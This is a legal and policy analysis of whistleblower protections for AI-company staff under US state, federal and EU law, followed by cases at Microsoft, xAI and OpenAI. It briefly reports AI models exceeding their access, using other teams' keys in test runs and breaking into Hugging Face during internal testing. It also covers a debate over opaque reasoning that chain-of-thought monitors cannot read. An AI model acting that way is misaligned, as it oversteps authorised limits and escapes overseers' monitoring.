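Connecticut has passed its own version. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out models that evade control, so an employee in Connecticut would have to connect such behaviour to a weapon, a cyberattack or another listed crime. The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation. The section forbids a developer to have a rule,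 policy or contract that allows it to retaliate for these reports, so a company that dismissed someone without relying on one might argue that the section did not apply.

### What New York removed and what it still has

New York removed employee protections from its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, when it amended the law in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amended law has no whistleblower provisions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists whistleblower protections among the obligations that California, New York and Illinois all impose, but the RAISE Act no longer includes them.

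But New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. LawAI points out that the New York law covers contractors, as well as substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The contractor who tested the model's safeguards would have a better claim under that law, which doesn't mention AI, than under SB 53. He would normally have to make a good-faith effort to notify the company before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

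This makes the removal from the RAISE Act less damaging than it looks. New York insiders are still protected against retaliation, though they lose an AI-specific rule and have no legal right to an anonymous channel or to quarterly reports that reach the board. Protection under these state laws generally depends on where a person works, so New York's broader rule does little for an evaluator in San Francisco.

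### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could give all of them the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any employer in the sector, regardless of the size of its models. Luskin notes that these workers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

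The bill protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations." An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second part of that definition, the sales engineer could report the pathogen problem without having to estimate how many people it could harm.

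Under the bill, a worker could take a concern to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to deal with it. If the company retaliated, the worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The worker could seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages. The bill would also cancel any agreement forcing the worker into arbitration.

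The bill protects giving information and helping with investigations or legal proceedings, but not refusing to do a piece of work. If an engineer declined to connect an unsafe model and told her manager why, the bill might protect her explanation, but the company could argue that it had disciplined her only for the refusal.

As of December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

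### Which of these laws protect a refusal

| Law | Who may report a danger when no law has been broken | Protection for refusing work |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Nobody | Yes, if the work would break the law |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees, for catastrophic risks | None of its own |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Any employee | Yes, if the employee believes in good faith that the work would break the law |
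| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered employees, for catastrophic risks | None of its own |
| Connecticut, online safety act | Covered employees, for a narrower list of catastrophic risks | None of its own |
| New York, general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the work would break the law or seriously endanger the public |
| Federal bill, S. 1792 | Employees, former employees and contractors | None |

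SB 53 still helps some Californians who refuse, because it places new legal duties on companies. If a company's framework requires a completed test before extensive internal use, an engineer who declines to deploy the untested model is refusing to take part in a violation, and section 1102.5 forbids the company to punish her.

An engineer who refuses to work on a launch takes a bigger risk than one who reports it. Section 1102.5 protects a report if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that it disclosed a breach. The clause on refusal lacks those words and covers refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation". An engineer who reasonably misreads the framework may therefore be protected if she reports the launch but not if she declines to work on it.

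If the launch is dangerous but lawful, neither California law protects her refusal. New York's law does if she reasonably believes the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific.

### Whether federal law could displace the state rules

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Ganz and Koch warned that such a ban would take away insiders' ability to speak up.

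That claim is mostly right about SB 53 but too strong about the general laws. The House's version of the ban made an exception for laws that treat AI the same as other technology. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer, so it would probably have survived, as would the general laws in Illinois and New York. But if the ban had blocked SB 53's duties on frameworks, false statements and incidents, California employees would have had far fewer breaches to report. The New York and Illinois laws would have lost less, because they also protect reports of danger.

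In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. He asked for exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, among other subjects, but the order did not mention whistleblowers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state whistleblower protections remain in force unless Congress or a court removes them.

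A lawsuit might strike down only some of these laws' provisions. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* expects the federal government to scrutinize that state's reporting mandates, which could raise free-speech objections because they compel companies to disclose information. A rule against punishing an employee does not compel disclosure. Under SB 53, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so employees could keep the right to report a catastrophic risk even if companies no longer had to publish a framework.

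Crowell & Moring considered federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term when Illinois's law was new, and Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption law since. The effect of any new proposal on covered employees would depend on its wording. If Congress banned state laws "regulating AI models", employees could still argue that a rule about dismissals regulates employment instead. A ban that explicitly covered frontier developers' safety duties would be harder to avoid, unless Congress added an exception for whistleblowers or passed S. 1792 alongside it.

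## The European Union's whistleblower rules for AI developers

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the EU's general whistleblower law to reports of breaches of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the one-sentence article. Protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

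The European Union's general whistleblower law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually known as the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an employee who sues her company normally relies on the national version.

### Who can claim protection

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees and members of management bodies, even non-executive directors. It also covers people who have left the company, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. California's SB 53 protects reports of a lawful but catastrophic danger only if they come from staff responsible for such risks. Under the Directive, a sales engineer who found that a model would help spread a pathogen would have the same standing as a biosecurity researcher.

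The protection extends to "facilitators", who confidentially help someone report, and to colleagues or relatives of that person who might face retaliation at work. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI staff, only individuals count as facilitators, so a support organisation does not.

Outside assessors probably qualify too, because the Directive covers reports of breaches in another organisation that a person deals with through work. It also protects organisations that the reporting person works for, and it lists early termination of a service contract as retaliation. If a METR assessor working under EU law reported a developer to the AI Office, and the developer cancelled METR's contract in response, METR itself might have a claim.

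### What the person has to believe

To qualify for protection, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She keeps her protection even if an investigation later finds no breach. She can report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely to occur".

"Breach" also includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. Suppose a developer has to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a manager picks tests he knows it will pass. An employee could report this as a breach even though the company has test results on file.

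Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. This rule does not cover an employee who honestly and reasonably misreads a log.

### Reporting inside the company, to an authority or in public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must assign an impartial person or department to follow up, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities have similar deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

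Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the person reporting doesn't fear retaliation. But the Directive lets people go straight to an authority, and those who report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same terms.

The Directive also protects someone who goes public, if one of these conditions holds:

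- She has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

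Koivula and Koch say an unanswered internal report is enough to meet the first condition, but the Directive also requires a report to an authority. The second condition follows much the same reasoning as Locke's example of the robber, in which the law would come too late to undo the harm. These rules probably explain why OpenAI's 2026 policy, which generally treats leaks to the media as misconduct, makes exceptions for staff in the EU.

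The colleague in the EU office could try to rely on the second condition, because the launch is a week away. But nine test runs in which a model used other teams' access keys would probably not be enough to show an imminent danger to the public. If she reports to an authority first and waits three months for an answer, the model will have been in use for most of that time.

### Proof, secrets and contracts

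The Directive's list of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, poor performance reviews, ostracism, blacklisting and psychiatric referrals, and threats of retaliation also count. This should help insiders who expect subtle penalties, although they still have to show that they suffered one.

In the EU, a dismissed researcher has to establish only that she reported and that she lost her job. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for dismissing her. This helps an employee who has no evidence of her manager's motives, whereas in California she must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. However, the Directive does not specify how strong the company's proof must be, while California requires the company to present clear and convincing evidence.

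Someone who reports anonymously keeps this protection if the company later identifies her. She may need to prove that she made the report, so keeping a record of it would be sensible.

She is not liable for violating a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Sending the nine logs and a description of the tests could meet this standard, but sending the model's weights almost certainly would not. If she committed a separate crime to get the material, such as breaking into a computer system, national criminal law still applies.

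Under Article 24 of the Directive, an employee cannot lose these rights through any agreement, company policy or condition of employment, including an arbitration agreement she signed before the dispute. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not remove her right to report a breach of the AI Act. A company could still pay her not to criticise conduct that falls outside the Directive.

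### How the AI Office's tool works

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, more than eight months before the protection against retaliation began. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that people who used the channel in the meantime had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Some could already claim protection under the Directive if their report also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

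According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Without giving their names, they can submit a report and documents in any EU language, then follow the report's progress and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. An official may need help understanding evidence like the nine logs. He could ask how closely the test environment resembled real use, and the colleague could answer without identifying herself.

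The EU AI Office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It plans to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had advised the Office on the channel's policies, thinks the safeguards look promising but could not verify them in practice.

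Members of the public have a weaker route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves. The tool also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for those complaints.

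The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, if those statistics are available centrally, but it places no such duty on the AI Office.

### What the Office can do with a report

Suppose an employee tells the Office that her company skipped a test it was supposed to run. The Office can demand the test records. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, then require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

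An insider can help most at the start by telling the Office which document to request, because the Office has to specify what information it wants. The company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, so leaving out a document that an insider has already described would be risky.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to inspect premises and interview people in investigations of certain AI systems, but not of general-purpose models. When the AI Office investigates a model, it may therefore depend heavily on staff who come forward voluntarily.

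The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. In others, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Neither account connects the requests to a whistleblower.

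The Office may be slow to use its strongest powers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Sending a report through the tool does not pause a launch while these staff consider it, and the colleague might receive an acknowledgement after the company has started using the model.

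An investigation can also put an anonymous source at risk. A company facing a fine can see material in the Commission's file, under rules summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules protect confidential information, but a manager who knows that only four people read certain logs might still guess the source. In November 2026 the Commission was drafting similar rules for cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

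### Which safety failures count as breaches

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties do little to make a model safe. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

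| What an employee finds | Whether it is a breach |
|---|---|
| Poor security around a model with systemic risk | Yes, an example that Koivula and Koch give |
| A serious incident that the company hides from the authorities | Very probably |
| A known loss-of-control risk in a released model that the company does nothing about | Probably, because it must reduce the risk |
| Safeguards that two competent people disagree about | Unclear |
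| A dangerous model that does not meet the definition of systemic risk | Probably not under the rules for general-purpose models |
| A dangerous model that the company uses only internally | Unclear |

For released models, these duties can give staff more to report than SB 53 does, because the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act itself rather than from a framework the company wrote. The employee also doesn't have to establish that the safeguards fell short of that duty, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think they did.

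Internal use is the largest gap in the rules. Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the rules protect people who report risks that arise only from internal deployment.

The colleague's company could argue that its coding model is a research tool it has never sold. She could answer that a model that writes and runs code for research teams every day has gone beyond testing, and that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A court could reasonably side with either. Help Net Security presents OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as the kind of incident the EU wants to prevent. But the models involved were in internal testing, so an employee who had warned the Office beforehand might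 have struggled to identify a violation of EU law.

Some duties do not apply yet. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, start in December 2027 or later.

The Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes it as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who told the Office about a danger she knew was lawful could have no claim under the Directive if her company dismissed her for it.

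### Staff who work outside the EU

The Act applies to American developers that offer their models in the EU, and AIWI confirms that their staff in California may use the AI Office's tool. But an evaluator in San Francisco with an ordinary Californian contract gets no EU protection against retaliation, so she could lose her job over a report even if it led the Office to fine her employer.

Californian law might not protect an employee who reports to the AI Office, because SB 53 does not name the office as a recipient. It would be safer to send the same information to the Attorney General, if it meets that law's conditions. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. That requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises them to consult a lawyer before reporting.

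Coverage is less certain for someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract, or elsewhere under an EU contract. Koivula and Koch think that the Directive covers both, but AIWI, which Koch founded, describes the protection more narrowly, as applying to people whose contracts EU law governs. If a company moves an American employee to its Dublin office, her protection may therefore depend on which law governs her contract, but it does not depend on her citizenship.

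The evaluator could also show the logs to her colleague in the EU, who could then report them. The Directive would protect the colleague if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the logs revealed a breach. It also covers a reporter's colleagues and facilitators, but the evaluator would struggle to enforce that protection against an employer in California.

### Gaps in national laws and the right to refuse

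By July 2025 every member state had adopted a law to implement the Directive, according to Koivula and Koch. The Commission had reported in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in their coverage of breaches and protection against retaliation. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and omits the AI Act, an employee may have to argue in court that Article 87 still protects people who report breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to update their laws late.

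Countries also differ in whether their authorities must accept anonymous reports, and in how easily someone can go public. In Ireland, where several American developers have offices, the government had not yet named a regulator to receive whistleblower reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote. An employee there could still report to the country's Protected Disclosures Commissioner. Koivula and Koch thought national authorities would probably offer stronger protection than the AI Office, even though the Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms.

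The EU's whistleblower rules do not give employees a right to refuse work. The Whistleblower Directive defines retaliation as a response to a report or a public disclosure, so it does not protect an engineer who declines to connect a model to the company's code without making either. Member states may give her more protection, and the Directive preserves any national right to consult a union or works council.

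An employee would be in a stronger position if she reported the breach before declining the work. If the company then dismissed her, the court would presume that it was punishing her for the report. The company could argue that it dismissed her for disobeying an instruction, but it would have to prove that this was the real reason and that it justified dismissal.

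## Employees who objected to a product at Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI

Between late 2023 and early 2026, Shane Jones at Microsoft, Devin Kim at xAI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI each objected to a product. Jones took his concern to a regulator, and there appears to be no report that Microsoft punished him. Kim and Beiermeister objected inside their companies, which later dismissed them. No court has decided whether either dismissal was retaliation, so the public record is mostly allegations, company statements and anonymous accounts.

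### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that made images from written requests. Jones, a software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for six years according to Windows Central, began testing it in November 2023. He found that it could produce violent and sexual pictures, sometimes when the user had not asked for them. In a letter quoted in ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, he wrote that the prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexually objectified image of a woman.

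He first took his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the tool (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* describes what followed. Microsoft refused to withdraw the tool after he warned the company in December. In January 2024 he posted his concerns on LinkedIn, then deleted the post when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to. He wrote to US senators that month and met Senate staff in February. On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

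Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to give it a mature age rating on phones. He asked the board for an independent investigation. He also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for children despite risks he said it knew about. That complaint fell within the authority of the FTC, which can act against deceptive marketing but does not approve AI products before release.

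Microsoft responded that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further (Fortune, 2024). Later that week, CNBC reported that Microsoft had started blocking some of the prompts involved. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, write that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action since receiving the letter.

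Jones departed from De George's order by writing to senators and posting publicly before he wrote to the board. But unlike the evaluator with nine bad runs, he could show the problem without disclosing confidential logs, because anyone could test Copilot Designer. CNBC tested it and produced similar images. Its tests did not show how often ordinary users would see such images, or whether the problem was serious enough to justify withdrawing the tool.

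### Devin Kim's warnings at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and began reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, that December. Most public information about Kim's dismissal comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed in a California court on 9 June 2026. It alleges that Kim gave the following warnings.

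| When | What Kim says he raised | Whom he says he told |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety, after xAI released an image generator | Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok might give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| From June 2025 | Grok had political and racial biases | Ba |
| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
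| August 2025 | A written report on racial discrimination by the model | The legal department, Ba and other leaders; later Musk, in a presentation |

Kim says Ba told him that "AI safety is useless" and that AI "will kill us all anyway". He also says that Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim alleges that the real cause was a clumsy attempt to counter a supposed bias in the model. He moved to the safety team full-time that month.

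On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the bias project, which he and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate the following week. Kim says Ba told him on Monday evening that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and says he got no reply.

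xAI and its owner SpaceX, which Kim is also suing, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have answered the allegations publicly, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

### The legal claims in Kim's lawsuit

Kim makes five claims:

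1. xAI violated section 1102.5 of the Labor Code by punishing him for reporting suspected breaches of law.
2. It violated section 98.6 of the same code, which also protects those reports.
3. The dismissal went against public policy, as set out in these sections and in a California statute on AI.
4. The same conduct was an unlawful or unfair business practice.
5. xAI broke the promise of good faith implied in his employment contract, because it dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

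He wants compensation for lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, and punitive damages. He does not specifically ask for his job back.

The first claim depends on whether Kim had reasonable cause to believe he was disclosing a violation of the law. Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary of the case, says section 1102.5 also covers threats to public safety, but the section itself requires a suspected violation. Kim's lawyers therefore have to connect his warnings to particular laws.

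Federal law bans giving weapons instructions to someone known to be planning violence. This ban seems hard to apply, because xAI would need to know what a particular user intended. Under a California provision, nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. This reads more like a statement of principle than a duty, so a court might decide that a private company cannot breach it.

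The consumer protection laws look more promising for Kim, who says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. If xAI did say this publicly, his August report would have given the company's lawyers evidence that the statement was false. His December 2024 complaint that safety had too few resources is weaker, since a company can underfund safety work without breaking any law.

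Kim cannot use SB 53 because xAI dismissed him two weeks before the governor signed it and more than three months before it took effect. If the same thing happened now, his place on the safety team would probably make him a covered employee, and his warnings about biological weapons might qualify for protection. But his last report and the planned demonstration concerned bias, which SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk does not cover. xAI could argue that it dismissed him over the bias work alone, although section 1102.5 might still protect his report on bias.

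### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. On 10 February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that she had been dismissed. The campaign group Demand Progress, responding to that report in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), said she had warned that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

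The Currency, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

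Either OpenAI's explanation or her denial may be true. A company should act on a credible complaint of discrimination even when the accused person has criticised a launch, and a duty of confidentiality to the colleague may prevent it from publishing its evidence. No court or outside investigator appears to have published a finding, and she does not appear to have sued.

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025 but postponed it, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. In March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which engineers found hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, some staff doubted that the feature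 served the company's mission, and investors saw little profit in it.

OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If that error rate applied to teenagers, the system would treat about 100,000 of every million as adults. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats before deciding what to do. The adult content option still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

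OpenAI's retreat suggests that Beiermeister's reported objections were reasonable, but it doesn't show why the company had dismissed her almost three months earlier. Opposition from so many other people could mean that executives were used to such objections and had no reason to single her out, or that they found hers especially inconvenient while they still hoped to launch.

### Why mixed motives are hard to prove

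In June 2022, SpaceX engineers circulated an open letter criticising Musk's sexual posts on Twitter. SpaceX dismissed four of them the next day, citing their role in "conceiving, writing, and distributing the Open Letter", according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. Managers seldom come this close to admitting that they are dismissing someone for raising a concern. SpaceX could hardly deny that the letter was the reason, though it could still argue that the law did not protect the letter.

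At xAI and OpenAI, the reason for the dismissal is disputed, and there may have been more than one. Ba could have resented Kim's warnings, thought the bias project was unproductive, and wanted to stop Kim's shares from vesting. If Kim shows that his reports probably contributed to his dismissal, xAI will have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. Avoiding the cost of his shares would probably not count as a legitimate reason.

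The timing of Kim's dismissal is limited evidence that his complaints caused it. He says he raised concerns in at least five of the ten months before he was dismissed, and someone who complains that often will usually have complained shortly before losing his job, whatever the reason. xAI could also point out that he moved to the safety team after months of complaints, which would be odd if the company wanted to silence him. The planned demonstration is stronger evidence because it gives Ba a reason to act that week.

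But Kim's meeting with Musk three days earlier suggests another possible motive. Kim says Musk told him at the meeting that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. If Ba knew about this conversation, he might have seen Kim as a rival. Dismissing Kim for that reason would be unfair, but it would not necessarily be retaliation for reporting a breach of law.

Ba's explanations could matter more. According to Kim, Hendrycks said that Ba repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal when the two argued about it that night. If, for illustration, jurors initially put the chance that the reports contributed to the dismissal at 30%, and think a manager is three times as likely to change his story if he is hiding retaliation, they should raise that chance to about 56%. That would be just enough for Kim to pass the first step, so one fairly modest piece of evidence could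 move the burden to xAI.

But the jury would have to believe Hendrycks, who is not a neutral witness. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president the week before the suit. Ba, who left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, could give his own account.

Kim's job also makes the evidence ambiguous, because safety staff are employed to report problems, and a complaint about their performance can be hard to separate from a complaint about their reports. When Ba said the project was "not working out", he could have meant that the work was poor or that he disliked what it found. A court could check whether xAI also ended other projects that had produced little.

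OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Beiermeister has nothing to do with the quality of her work, so a court would instead consider whether the colleague complained before Beiermeister opposed adult mode, who investigated, and whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objections. OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had dismissed others for similar conduct, and hers would be stronger if it normally gave them a warning. A company could use even a well-founded complaint as an excuse to dismiss a critic it would otherwise have kept.

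Companies hold most of this evidence, and an employee may need to sue to obtain it. Arbitration can keep the evidence she obtains from the public. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX engineers stay in open court despite their arbitration agreements, but it relied on a 2022 law about sexual assault and sexual harassment disputes. If Kim signed a similar agreement, that law would probably not help him, because he does not allege harassment.

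### Which harms fall below a catastrophic-risk threshold

Most of the harms that Jones, Kim and Beiermeister reportedly raised fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only certain kinds of mass-casualty or billion-dollar incidents.

| Harm | Whether it could meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| Violent or sexual images from Copilot Designer | No |
| Racial bias in Grok's answers | No, even if it affects millions of people |
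| Expert-level help from Grok with biological weapons | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Erotic conversations that reach children | No |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT that contributes to suicides | No, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents |

Some grave harms may still not meet the threshold. KQED reports a woman's allegation that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web.

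In California, someone who reports one of these smaller or more scattered harms therefore usually needs to suspect a breach of another law. Staff who discover that a model produces child sexual abuse material can easily identify one. Bias in a chatbot's answers is harder to link to a breach, because American discrimination laws mostly govern particular decisions, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant. An engineer who finds that a model favours one racial group might have no clear breach to report until a customer uses the model to make such a decision.

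## The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never shared anything confidential and that the company's reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been talking to outside assessors because OpenAI had assigned him to, so the case also raises the question of what employees can safely tell assessors their company has invited in.

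### The argument over readable reasoning

Since late 2024 OpenAI has built reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Researchers read this working, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is trying to do. If a model used another team's access keys, for example, its chain of thought might show whether it had identified this as outside its authorised scope.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing more opaque models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt,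 then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that developers avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a senior executive and a board member, which is about as high as an employee can escalate. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without the company's secrets.

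Korbak's dispute was about how much outside investigators could see. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact for the investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

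### From a press report to three dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried about an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers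 Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

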